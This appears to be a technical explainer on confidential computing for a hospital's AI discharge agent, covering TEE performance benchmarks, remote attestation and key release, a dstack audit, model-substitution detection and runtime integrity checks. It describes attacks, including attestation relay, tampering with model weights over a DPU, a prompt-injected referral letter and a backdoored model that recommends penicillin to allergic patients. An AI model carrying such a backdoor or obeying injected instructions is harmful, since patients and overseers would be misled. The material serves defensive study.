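Asad and Grunseid ran their main benchmark on one server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors, Intel TDX and eight B200 GPUs. They tested each workload with confidential mode on and off, using the same disks and GPUs. In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters, and SGLang is another model server.

| Model and set-up | Requests at once | Tokens in / out | Throughput lost |
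|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one GPU, standard SGLang | 16–64 | Not stated | 34–39% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, one GPU, standard vLLM | 8 | Not stated | 33% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B), one GPU, overlap off | 16–64 | Not stated | 1.7–2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one GPU, patched SGLang | 1–32 | 1,024 / 256 | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), eight GPUs, patched SGLang | 32 | 1,024 / 256 | 14.4% |
| Same model, eight GPUs | 32 | 1,024 / 2,048 | 2.8–3.6% |
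| Same model, four GPUs | 32 | 1,024 / 2,048 | 1.5% |
| Same model, eight GPUs | 16 | 32,768 / 2,048 | None measurable |

Asad and Grunseid put the cost at 1–3% for a correctly configured system. That configuration includes patches that were not yet in the standard releases of the model servers, so a hospital that installs a standard release should expect a cost closer to those in the first two rows.

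They attribute the gap between the 39% and 2% results on one GPU to a single software setting, but the two results also came from different models. Qwen3-8B takes about 5 ms per token and Nemotron about 22 ms at the same load, so Nemotron would hide a fixed delay better under any setting. Another single-GPU test gives better evidence for the patches, which cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, matching normal operation.

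Encrypting the links between GPUs slows the system further. It reduced bandwidth by 10–18%, and small writes from one GPU to another took about four times as long. Most of the slowdown occurs while the model processes the prompt, when the GPUs exchange the most data. Agents often output only a short tool call, so this delay takes up a larger share of their total time than it would with a long answer. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput, so it makes sense to split a model across no more GPUs than it needs.

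### NVIDIA's 98% and other measurements

NVIDIA claims that inference in confidential mode reaches up to 98% of normal performance. Its published results cover one model, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, on B300s with a patched version of SGLang. Across 14 combinations of load and prompt length, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average loss of just under 4%. Only two combinations lost 2% or less, so the claim is fair as a best case for a very large model on tuned software. NVIDIA lists time to first token among its metrics, but the results table has no figures for it. These figures matter for agents that make many short calls, because they wait for a first token on every call.

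Early results on Hopper were also encouraging. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) reported a loss below 7% for most queries and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter model. But that model took about 400 ms to generate each token on the H100, so almost any added delay would be small by comparison. For the two smaller models, time to first token rose by 18–26%. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues rented H100s from Microsoft Azure and measured losses of 4.4–7.5% for a seven-billion-parameter model.

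Later measurements on Hopper showed larger slowdowns. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on Google Cloud for Mozilla's Anonym. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as a share of confidential throughput. As a share of normal throughput, the losses are 15% and 17%. Average time to first token rose by 22% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one.

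Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, measured the inference speed of an eight-billion-parameter model on an H200 with 128 input tokens and 128 output tokens. Their EnclaveX system attests individual applications inside a confidential VM. This extra layer had no measurable effect on speed, but confidential mode itself slowed inference substantially. They report a throughput overhead of 62.8% for single requests and 35.0% for batches of 64, while the delay between tokens grew by 73.9% and 35.2%, respectively. These figures fit together best if the overhead is the lost throughput divided by the confidential throughput. In that case, confidential mode reduced normal throughput by about 39% for single requests and 26% for batches of 64.

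The table puts all these results on the same basis.

| Study | GPU | Model size | Share of normal throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100, H200 | 8B–70B | 0–9% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 7B | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 7B and 30B | 15% and 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | 8B | About 26–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 8B–397B | 0–39% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 26B–120B | 1–28% |
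| NVIDIA | B300 | 397B | 1–7.5% |

Schambach and colleagues lost several times as much speed as Chrapek and colleagues with a model of similar size. One likely reason is that Schambach's team used NVIDIA's optimised inference software and compressed 8-bit weights, which shorten each step and leave less time to hide a fixed delay. Neither team tested this explanation. Buyers need to know the model, batch size and software version to interpret a quoted percentage.

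Percentages also understate the slowdown on a busy server. In Wang and colleagues' test of the larger model, the confidential server stopped gaining throughput at 32 simultaneous requests, while the ordinary one kept improving until 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds on the confidential server and 2.9 seconds on the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15–25% extra capacity and then finding the saturation point for each model.

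### Running the model on the processor

The processor encrypts its RAM, which slows every memory access even when there are no GPU launches to encrypt. Chrapek and colleagues, whose work Intel partly funded, ran a seven-billion-parameter model on one Intel processor. Compared with the same machine without a TEE or virtualisation, throughput fell by 4.8–6.2% in SGX and 5.5–10.7% in TDX. An ordinary virtual machine lowers throughput by 1.8–5.4%, so a hospital that already rents virtual machines would notice only part of the TDX loss.

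For larger models, which need the memory of two processors, the TDX loss rose to 12–24%. Data moving between the processors must be encrypted, and TDX also did not apply instructions to keep data near the processor that uses it. SGX overhead was much higher, at up to 230%.

At the cloud prices Chrapek and colleagues used, generating text on a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much as on a TDX processor when requests were few and short. The difference disappeared at a batch size of 128 or with longer prompts. In their tests, a document search slowed by 6–7% when it and its database ran inside TDX. A hospital could therefore keep the agent's search and a small model on the processor with a modest slowdown, but an agent that reads long patient notes will soon need the GPU.

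### Which agent workloads suffer most

Launch delays and blocked copies slow small models on fast GPUs the most, particularly with only a few requests at a time. An agent that uses an eight-billion-parameter model to choose its next tool is a typical case. The slowdown is also greater for short prompts than for long ones. In Schambach and colleagues' tests, time to first token rose by 38% with the shortest prompts (32 tokens) and by 11% with the longest (1,024 tokens).

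Moving the KV cache to CPU memory is the other slow pattern. Agents often wait for a database or a person, and a busy server may move a waiting agent's cache out of the GPU. When the reply arrives, the cache has to come back through the slow encrypted path. Yin and Wang restored 1.1 GiB of cache per request on a B300, and time to first token rose from 405 to 935 ms. Transfer speed explains only about 85 ms of that increase. They attribute the rest to competition with the scheduler's copies, and turning off overlapped scheduling cut the time to 413 ms.

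Asad and Grunseid advise against moving the cache at all. If a server has to move it, it can move only part of it. On an RTX Pro 6000 in confidential mode, Yin and Wang moved only the parts that requests had used at least twice, and time to first token fell from 1,615 to 544 ms.

Confidential mode also slows model loading. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped models in and out of an H100 and got 45–70% more throughput with confidential mode off. An agent that switches between several models on one GPU would face this slowdown throughout the day. Restarts can also be slow. In confidential mode, a 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds to load on a B300 with vLLM's default loader, and 8.4 seconds with a loader Yin and Wang designed for the purpose. Attestation adds little time by comparison. Schambach and colleagues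 measured about 1.2 seconds, although they ran every service on one machine and skipped some checks.

### What the agent tests leave out

Most of these benchmarks send independent prompts to a model, but a few teams have tested agents. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that runs several agents in one confidential VM. In a test with mock websites, an eight-billion-parameter model on an H100 took up to 31 turns per task. Each turn took 7% longer on average than with ordinary VMs and 36% longer than with containers. These figures don't isolate the slowdown from confidential mode, because the baselines gave each agent its own VM or container and the timings included start-up. The Omega prototype also lacked part of its planned isolation. *AgenTEE* (2026) reports an overhead below 5.15% for agents on edge devices, based on nine queries to models of about one billion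 parameters or fewer.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that logging every disclosure of user data added 0.44% overhead across 723 agent tasks on an H100 in confidential mode. The tasks averaged 18.5 tool calls and about two and a half minutes each. The runs with and without logging both used confidential mode, so the comparison doesn't measure the overhead of the mode itself. The team also turned off the movement of KV cache to CPU memory.

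None of these studies compares confidential and ordinary operation over an hours-long session of tool use, in which the context grows and the cache moves off the GPU and back. Evidence on the slowest responses is also thin, because Wang and colleagues report only averages and medians. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers, which large deployments use to process prompts on one machine and generate text on another. A hospital can compare the two modes over long sessions with its own agent by recording a day of discharge sessions and replaying them with confidential mode on and off.

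## How remote attestation leads to the release of a key

The hospital can encrypt the discharge agent's disk, but the agent needs the key every time its VM starts. Usually, a separate system called a key broker holds the key and releases it only after a successful attestation. If the key were in the VM's boot image, the host operator could read it, because the operator stores that image. If the broker sent the key to any machine that requested it, the operator could start a different VM and request the key from there.

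The hospital is the relying party because it acts on the attestation result. A verifier checks the evidence, and the key broker applies the hospital's rules about who may have the key. One server can do both jobs, but the hospital shouldn't let the host operator run it, because the operator could then change the rules.

### The random number and the processor's report

When the agent's VM boots, it contacts the broker, which replies with a nonce, a random number the broker has not used before. The VM must include the nonce in its report. Otherwise, the host operator could record a valid report, change the VM's software and send the old report again. Encrypted web connections use nonces too, but *REIM* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, points out that those nonces are unrelated to the freshness of attestation evidence.

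The processor supplies the rest of the report. On Intel TDX, the main fields are a set of registers and a short space for the VM's own data. The table, based on zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025), shows what these fields contain in dstack, an open-source system from Phala Network for running containers in TDX virtual machines.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| MRSEAM | Hash of the TDX module, the Intel software that manages confidential VMs |
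| MRTD | Hash of the VM's first firmware, fixed at launch |
| RTMR0 | Further measurements that the firmware makes as it starts |
| RTMR1 | The kernel and the initramfs, a small temporary file system used during boot |
| RTMR2 | The kernel's command line, including a hash of the main file system |
| RTMR3 | The application, including a hash of the file that lists its containers |
| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes that the VM's software chooses, such as the nonce |

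Software can't write a value of its choice into the RTMR registers. It can only extend them:

*R*_new = H(*R*_old ‖ H(*x*))

Here *x* is the item being measured, H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values. The final value depends on all the measured items and their order, and nothing inside the VM can reset it.

A remote party can't yet check this report, because it is valid only on the machine that made it. The VM passes it to a quoting enclave, a small SGX program that runs outside the VM on the same machine. The enclave signs the report with a key derived from a secret in the chip, and Intel's certificates link that key to Intel's root certificate. The signed report is called a quote. The cloud company runs the quoting enclave, but SGX is meant to keep it from altering the enclave or extracting the key.

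*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes how the security firm CENSUS tested this procedure on Google Cloud with TDX and an H100. To check the quote, the verifier follows the certificates up to Intel's root, checks Intel's revocation lists and verifies the signature. It also checks that the nonce is correct and debugging is off, and compares the registers with the reference values.

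A customer can make these checks with Intel's public data or send the quote to Intel Trust Authority, an online service that returns a signed verdict. The service saves work but adds another party to trust. The customer still has to check the signature on the verdict and compare the values in it with the quote.

The hospital can compute many of the reference values itself from the boot image it built. dstack includes a tool that does this on a computer without TDX. CENSUS built an Ubuntu image and predicted RTMR1 exactly. It also rebuilt the quoting enclave from Intel's source code and got the same hash as Intel's version. But CENSUS found no equivalent method for the TDX module, so the hospital has to accept the MRSEAM value from Intel or the cloud company.

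### The GPU's certificates and measurements

The GPU signs its own report with an Attestation Key. It derives this key at boot from the secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. The GPU signs the Attestation Key's certificate with its Device Identity Key, which NVIDIA burned into the chip and issues a certificate for.

Gu and colleagues traced the checks by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's attestation tools and driver. In the arrangement they studied, the verifier runs inside the confidential VM and starts by collecting five certificates:

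- The Attestation Certificate contains the public half of the Attestation Key. It comes from the GPU.
- The Device Identity Certificate identifies this particular chip as a genuine NVIDIA GPU. It also comes from the GPU.
- The Provisioner Certificate belongs to the NVIDIA authority that signs device certificates. The driver supplies it.
- The Model Certificate links the Provisioner Certificate to the root. The driver supplies this one too.
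- The Root Certificate is NVIDIA's own, and it signs itself.

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but a compromised driver could provide a false one with a matching false chain beneath it. The verifier therefore discards the supplied root certificate and uses its own stored copy. It checks the signatures up the chain and queries NVIDIA's online status service to find out whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

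The verifier requests the attestation report only after this step. The report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. The verifier uses these identifiers to download the matching reference values from NVIDIA, in files called Reference Integrity Manifests.

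NVIDIA signs the manifests, and each has its own certificate chain, which the verifier completes with another locally stored root. The verifier then compares the measurements with the values the manifests allow. The GPU fails the check if any measurement doesn't match. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

The hospital can't calculate these reference values because most of the firmware is closed. A match confirms that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA published, but the hospital has to trust NVIDIA about what that firmware does.

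According to CENSUS, the GPU's report covers the VBIOS, the chip's fuses and the firmware that the driver loads, but not the driver's own code. A tampered driver could interfere with the key exchange described earlier and expose traffic sent to the GPU. The driver is part of the VM's file system, so the CPU's report has to cover it. Intel likewise describes GPU-only attestation as incomplete and recommends a composite check of the CPU and GPU. One request can include up to eight GPUs.

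Intel's composite check didn't work on Google Cloud when CENSUS tried it in April 2025, so the team combined the CPU and GPU reports by hand. The client first checked the CPU's quote, which contained a hash of the VM's connection certificate. It then connected to the VM, confirmed that the certificate matched the hash, and requested the GPU's attestation through that connection. The VM, not the client, generated the nonce for the GPU, so the client relied on the software it had just checked to request the report from the right GPU.

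### Sending the key to the right machine

Even with two valid reports, the hospital doesn't yet know who is at the other end of the connection. Suppose the host operator runs the genuine agent in one VM and a hostile program in another. The hostile program contacts the broker and receives a nonce. The operator passes the nonce to the genuine agent's VM, gets a valid report, and has the hostile program send it to the broker. Every signature is correct and the nonce is fresh, so the broker sends the key for the patient records to the hostile program's VM.

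Attested TLS prevents this. TLS is the standard protocol for encrypted connections, and each server proves its identity with a private key and a matching certificate. In the attested version, the VM's software generates a new key pair and puts the public key, or a hash of it, in REPORTDATA before it requests the quote. The certificate then carries the quote inside it. zkSecurity lists the checks that a client makes in dstack's version:

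1. Check the certificate's ordinary signatures.
2. Extract the quote and check Intel's signature on it.
3. Replay the log of boot events, recalculate the RTMR registers and compare them with the quote.
4. Check that REPORTDATA matches the public key in the certificate.

The last check stops the operator's relay. If the operator uses the genuine VM's certificate, the hostile program can't complete the connection because it doesn't have the private key. If the operator substitutes another key, that key doesn't match the quote.

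The arrangement depends on the private key staying inside the VM. Another IETF draft describes how a certificate authority can demand evidence that a TEE protects the key before issuing a certificate.

The certificate that dstack generates links the key to a set of measurements, but it contains no nonce from the client, so it doesn't by itself show how recent the measurements are. CENSUS put both the nonce and the certificate's hash in the quote, so that the quote shows both freshness and identity.

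A key broker can get the same protection without a special certificate. In Confidential Containers, the VM generates a key pair, and the evidence contains a hash computed over both the nonce and the public key. The broker encrypts the secret with that public key, so only the VM that produced the evidence can decrypt the secret.

### How one changed byte stops the release

Suppose the host operator wants the agent's VM to start with a weakened boot image. The operator changes one byte in the initramfs so that it skips an integrity check. RTMR1 starts at zero, and the boot process extends it twice:

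*R*₁ = H(0 ‖ H(kernel))

*R*₂ = H(*R*₁ ‖ H(initramfs))

With the approved image, *R*₂ begins, say, 9c41. The changed byte gives the initramfs a different hash, and *R*₂ now begins 07be. The quoting enclave still signs the quote, because it doesn't check whether software is approved. The verifier confirms that the signature and nonce are correct, but *R*₂ does not match the reference value, so the broker does not release the key. The VM keeps running, but the disk with the penicillin allergy and the recipient list stays locked.

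The operator can't bring the register to the approved value with another extension, because nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that makes the hash equal that value.

Changing a byte in the main file system also prevents the key's release. Linux checks that file system against a hash on the kernel's command line, and the check fails if the operator changes only the file system. If the operator changes the hash as well, RTMR2 changes and the broker refuses to release the key.

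The hospital's own security updates also change these values. If staff install a new kernel without first registering new reference values, the agent can't open its memory after the restart. Someone has to approve each update, and that person can also approve a hostile image.

### Confidential Containers and NVIDIA's reference architecture

Few hospitals will write this software themselves. The open-source project Confidential Containers packages it for Kubernetes, which many companies use to run containers across groups of servers. A related project, Kata Containers, starts each pod (a group of containers that run together) in its own confidential VM.

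Inside the VM, the Confidential Data Hub requests secrets and the Attestation Agent collects the evidence. Outside the VM, Trustee, a set of three services described in NVIDIA's *Attestation*, decides whether to release them. The Key Broker Service receives requests and releases secrets, the Attestation Service checks the evidence, and the Reference Value Provider Service stores the known-good values. For GPUs, Trustee uses NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which, according to Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover*, is a cloud service that keeps the reference values for GPU firmware. The hospital therefore depends on NVIDIA for the GPU, the reference values, and the check of the evidence against those values.

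NVIDIA's reference architecture combines these parts with its GPU software. The main case in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* is a company that wants to run its model on a customer's machines without letting the customer's administrators copy the weights. The steps in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* follow that case, but they work equally well for the agent's memory. In the hospital, they look like this:

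1. The model company signs the container image, encrypts the model and sets the rules for releasing its key. The hospital does the same for the memory key.
2. The people who run the platform register reference values for the VM, the image, the GPU and the runtime policy.
3. Kubernetes assigns the pod to a suitable server, and Kata starts it in a confidential VM.
4. The Confidential Data Hub requests the keys, and the Attestation Agent obtains a nonce and collects the evidence.
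5. Trustee checks the evidence and sends the keys into the VM over a secure channel.
6. The agent decrypts the model and its memory, and only then accepts requests.

The second step needs care in the hospital's case. If the hospital wants to exclude the people who run the platform, it should supply the reference values for its own image and control the release policy.

The package also prevents two ways of bypassing the attestation. First, the VM takes over the host's usual job of downloading container images, then checks their signatures and decrypts them in protected memory. Second, a policy inside the VM blocks administrators from running commands inside a container, which Kubernetes normally allows. An administrator could otherwise use such commands to read the agent's memory once the broker had released the key. NVIDIA tells users to attach this policy to the workload's configuration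 so that the attestation covers it.

Other settings from Kubernetes remain untrusted. NVIDIA warns that the host can change ordinary environment variables, so the hospital should deliver anything sensitive, such as the address of its mail server, as a sealed secret. The architecture also requires every GPU in a server to be in confidential mode. As in Hopper's multi-GPU mode, a VM that uses more than one GPU must have all of the server's GPUs. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list the B200 and the RTX Pro 6000 among the supported GPUs.

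NVIDIA leaves the production version of the attestation service to the upstream project and the customer. By default, Trustee refuses any request without valid evidence from a TEE. The hospital still has to write a release policy that lists its own agent's measurements, because another customer's VM can also produce valid evidence.

None of this stops the text attacker, whose hostile referral letter reaches an agent with its memory already unlocked.

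### How dstack's key service could undo the attestation

Two consultants from zkSecurity reviewed parts of dstack in May and June 2025. They reported 14 findings, one of high and seven of medium severity. The finding most relevant to key release concerns the key management service, dstack's equivalent of a key broker, in the test set-up that the project's instructions described.

dstack gives an application the same keys after an upgrade, so that it can still read its old data. The service is supposed to check first that somebody has approved the upgrade. In the test set-up it had no upgrade policy, so it returned the original keys whatever the new version contained. For the hospital, an attack would go as follows:

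1. The hospital deploys the agent, and the service issues the key to its disk.
2. The host operator adds a script to the agent's deployment file. dstack runs such scripts with full administrator rights before it starts the containers.
3. The VM restarts and records the hash of the altered file in RTMR3, and the processor signs a genuine quote.
4. The service accepts the quote without comparing that hash with an approved value, and releases the original key.
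5. The script sends the key or the patient records to the operator.

The attestation worked correctly, and the quote contained evidence of the change, but the service ignored it. zkSecurity rated the problem as medium severity and recommended that the default set-up either require a policy or give clear guidance on one. Phala extended the documentation. The problem did not affect users who had set up a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) to authorise specific upgrades.

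Another finding was that dstack didn't check whether secrets sent to the VM, such as passwords for outside services, came from the developer. It encrypted them with the application's public key, which kept the host operator from reading them. But the operator could use the same public key to encrypt different values and swap them in. In the hospital, the operator might replace the agent's email credentials with those for an account the operator controls, and read every discharge letter sent through it. The attack worked only on variables that the deployment file allowed. Phala added a security guide and planned a way to authenticate the values.

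zkSecurity also found that dstack's library for checking quotes ignored revocation. Intel's revocation list from June 2025 already included certificates that Intel had withdrawn because of compromised keys, so the library could have accepted a quote signed with a stolen key. The developers have since added the check.

The deployment file could also name a container image by a movable label such as "latest", so anyone who controlled the image store could replace the agent's program without changing the hash in RTMR3. NVIDIA warns in its instructions for a test installation that version 0.21.0 of Trustee also downloads whatever images are currently labelled "latest", and it lists fixed versions to use instead. This matters more for a key broker than for most software, because a malicious broker could give away every key it holds.

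The audit covered little of dstack's key service, and zkSecurity recommended a separate review of it. With dstack or any other system, a hospital can test the most important behaviour before it stores any patient data by changing one line of the deployment file, restarting the agent and confirming that the broker refuses to release the key.

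## What a valid attestation proves about a model and an agent

Even if the hospital passes that test, no chip is compromised and every signature is genuine, the discharge agent could still be using a different language model from the one the hospital chose. The GPU's report covers firmware and configuration, and the processor's registers cover the boot image and the list of containers, but standard measurements don't cover the model's weights. An eight-billion-parameter model is about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, so servers usually fetch the weights after boot, and the hardware treats them like any other data.

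Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the model separate from the program that loads it. In their design, the program inside the TEE is a generic loader that receives a model, decrypts it and runs it. The loader contains no weights or other secrets, because anyone with a copy of its image could extract them. One loader can therefore serve many models, and its measurement is the same whichever model it runs.

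### Why testing a model from outside falls short

Many agents call a model hosted by another company, which can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper one. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, or a quantised version, which stores each weight in fewer bits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a customer could detect the substitution from the answers alone.

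The first experiment used classifiers, trained on 10,000 samples per version, to tell a model's text from that of its quantised version. Across four models, two kinds of quantisation and four classifiers, accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier reached about 98% accuracy when the models came from different families and about 80% for large and small models of the same family.

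Asking the models to identify themselves didn't work either. They could name their model family, but they were right about their size or quantisation less than 5% of the time. A provider can also add a hidden instruction for the model to claim another identity.

Another test compares two sets of answers statistically. The customer sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, and computes

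MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are answers from the provider, *y* and *y*′ are answers from the trusted copy, and *k* counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If both sources run the same model, answers match across the two sets as often as within each set, and the result is close to zero. Cai and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 5%. For smaller models, the test caught an 8-bit substitute in under 20% of trials, and usually in about 5%, which is roughly the false-alarm rate. It worked better on larger models, but became weaker when the provider mixed genuine answers with substituted ones.

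A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Token probabilities make substitution easier to detect, but in March 2025 four of the 11 providers the team listed did not supply them.

Later work has tried other signals. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses the reasoning summaries that some hosted services display, because many stronger methods need internal access that customers don't have. *IMMACULATE* (2026) also covers overbilling, in which a provider charges for more tokens than the model processed. Tests of the answer's text can't detect overbilling because it leaves no trace there. IMMACULATE relies on proofs about the computation rather than on a TEE.

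Cai and colleagues suggest TEEs as a way to get firmer evidence, provided that the companies hosting the models adopt them.

### How measured code can vouch for the weights

The processor can measure a loader that identifies the model, which the processor can't do itself. When the hospital's VM starts, the loader copies the weights into the VM's private memory and computes their hash, *h*. It can compare *h* with an approved value in a measured configuration file and stop if they differ. Or it can extend the RTMR3 register with *h*, and the verifier finds *h* in the measurement log.

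The hospital can trust the hash of the weights because the chip measured the firmware, the firmware and kernel measured the next stages, and the approved loader measured the weights. An unmeasured loader could report any hash, regardless of which weights it loaded.

The loader has to hash the copy of the model it will use, just as the GPU's security processor has to with its firmware. Otherwise, the host operator could supply the genuine model for hashing and a different one to run.

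Hashing a large model is slow. At 2 GB per second, one processor core needs 8 seconds for a 16 GB model and more than three minutes for a 400 GB model. A Merkle tree lets several cores share the work. The loader splits the file into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the hashes in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. If the hospital changes an adapter, the loader recalculates only that adapter's branch of the tree. Linux can also keep a Merkle tree for a read-only disk and check each block as it reads it from storage.

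The other method is to encrypt the model, as NVIDIA's reference architecture does, and have a broker release the key only to an approved loader. If the model company uses an authenticated cipher such as AES-GCM, decryption also fails if the file has changed.

Encryption mainly protects the model company. The hospital learns only that somebody with the key produced the file. If the company encrypts a smaller model with the same key, the loader accepts it. The hospital needs a hash as well as encryption to detect this substitution.

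The hospital also needs a hash to compare with *h*. For an open-weight model, staff can download the files from the developer and compute the hash themselves. For a closed model, the developer has to publish the hash. The hospital can't inspect a closed model, but it can confirm that every server runs the same one. It can also ask an outside laboratory to test a model, record the hash with the test results, and check later that the agent is using the same model. Without the hash, the test results may be for a different model from the one the hospital uses.

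### What can still go wrong with the right weights

The same weights can give different answers under different settings. Some model servers can quantise weights while loading them, so a loader could record the hash of the full-precision file and then run an 8-bit version. A hidden system prompt or an extra adapter can change the answers too. The measured configuration must therefore include the numerical precision, the adapters, the system prompt and the rules for choosing each token.

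The provider could also run one genuine attested server and route most requests elsewhere. Attested TLS prevents this if the connection from the hospital's software ends inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which the service provider decrypts the request outside the TEE and forwards it. The provider can then read the patient's notes and choose which machine gets them. The loader's code also matters, because an approved program with open network access could forward a request to another model.

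A valid attestation is not evidence that the model behaves well. Suppose somebody trains a model to recommend penicillin whenever a letter contains a certain phrase, even if penicillin is on the patient's allergy list. The model's hash doesn't reveal this backdoor. If the hospital approves that hash, attestation will confirm that the agent is running the backdoored model, unaltered.

| Evidence the hospital has | Can the host operator copy the weights? | Can someone alter the weights before loading? | Can the provider substitute another model? | Is the model free of backdoors? |
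|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU and GPU attestation only | Yes, if the weights arrive unencrypted | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Weights encrypted to a released key | No, while the TEE and the broker are secure | No, unless that person has the key | Yes, if the provider has the key | Unknown |
| Measured hash of the weights | Yes, if the weights arrive unencrypted | No | Only through settings, adapters or routing | Unknown |
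| Both, with measured settings and a connection that ends in the TEE | No, while the TEE and the broker are secure | No | No, if the approved code forwards nothing | Unknown |

### The Eclypsium demonstration

All the checks described so far happen before or during loading. In October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium published an attack that changes a model after it has loaded. According to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), NVIDIA partnered with the firm on the demonstration.

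Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, which carries CNN's report, describes how researchers remotely tampered with a model's weights and greatly increased the probability it assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another case, a model on a tampered machine told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

The attacker generally needs network access to either the data processing unit (DPU) or the baseboard management controller. The DPU is a chip that handles networking and other support work in a data centre, and technicians use the controller to manage a server remotely. Certain security settings also have to be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the server's memory. The attack takes less than a minute, and the user sees nothing unusual.

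Eclypsium uses the term "integrity gap" for the difference between the model that somebody verified and the model that produces the answers (*Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, International Business Times, 2026). *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes the firm's example of a subtle change, in which a coding model becomes slightly more likely to weaken the checks on security certificates or to choose an unsafe software package. Hardware faults that flip bits in the weights can cause similar changes.

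NVIDIA told CNN that it found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Two outside experts found the results credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, considered the method fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks. He and NVIDIA are probably right that the method is old, but its use to change a model's medical advice makes it more serious.

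Scripps News doesn't report whether GPU confidential mode was on. If the mode works as NVIDIA designed it, this route should fail, because the processor keeps devices such as the DPU out of the VM's private memory and the GPU's firewall blocks outside access to the weights. The demonstration is therefore better evidence against loading a verified model onto an ordinary server than against confidential computing. The hospital should require an attestation that covers the memory protections, since Eclypsium notes that their effect depends on configuration.

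Geller reports that the easiest target is the host that runs the model, including its operating system, kernel and graphics drivers. A confidential VM has its own versions of all three, and an intruder who gets in through one of them can change the weights even when confidential mode is on.

### What the agent takes in after launch

Measuring the weights is not enough to verify an agent. ADMIN Magazine's *Detecting system compromise* explains that a measurement at load time can't include the state of a running program, because that state doesn't exist yet.

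Suppose the hospital's VM starts at 8:00, passes attestation and gets its key. At 8:20, the agent reads a referral letter with a hidden instruction. At 8:40, it retrieves an old record that somebody may have poisoned weeks earlier. At 9:00, it downloads a new version of a PDF-reading tool. At 9:30, a malicious PDF exploits a bug in the tool, and the attacker's code starts running inside the VM.

At 10:00, the hospital requests another attestation with a new nonce. The processor signs a new quote, but the register values are the same as at 8:00 because nothing has extended the registers since. The new nonce shows that the signature is recent, but it doesn't make the processor measure the VM again, so the measurements are still two hours old.

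Repeating the same attestation still detects a VM that has restarted with another image, and it lets the verifier apply new information, such as a certificate that Intel has revoked since 8:00. To detect the downloaded tool, however, the hospital needs software that keeps measuring after launch.

### Measuring while the agent runs

Linux includes such software, called the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). It can hash each program file before the program runs, add the hash to a log and extend a register, usually in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a security chip or its virtual equivalent. The verifier compares each log entry with a list of approved files. If the hospital had set this up, the new PDF tool would appear in the log at 9:00, and the verifier could reject it.

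Keylime's *Attestation Security* describes an open-source tool that automates these checks. It can verify a machine's boot log, IMA log and TPM registers. Keylime's documentation warns that users have to trust the reported result, whose reliability depends heavily on how the organisation deploys the service.

Bohling, Mueller and colleagues (2020) list gaps in what IMA records, including programs that a user loads into the kernel through a mechanism called eBPF, and input that a program receives directly instead of from a file. Direct input matters for agents because an agent may write a short script and pass it straight to the Python interpreter. IMA then records that Python ran, which the hospital expects, but doesn't record the script.

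Bohling and colleagues also demonstrated a more basic weakness, a gap between check and use. In their attack, a malicious file ran even though IMA had measured the correct value. A loader leaves the same kind of gap when it hashes one copy of the weights and runs another. Software can close this gap by copying a file into protected memory and using only that copy, or by checking each block on every read.

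The exploit at 9:30 is harder to catch than the download at 9:00 because it may change no files. The attacker's code runs inside a process that began as an approved program. Runtime integrity tools therefore inspect memory, for example by checking whether the kernel's internal tables still point to the kernel's own code. They work best on memory contents that should never change. An agent's context changes with every message, so the hospital has no reference value for it.

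Attackers can also target the measuring tool. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that monitoring tools based on eBPF can give false results if an intruder has compromised the eBPF program. A safer design puts the tool where the agent's processes can't change it. AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, offers four privilege levels inside one VM, so a small monitor can run at a higher level than the operating system. The verifier also needs to establish the order of events, because a monitor's report is worth little unless something more trustworthy checked the monitor first.

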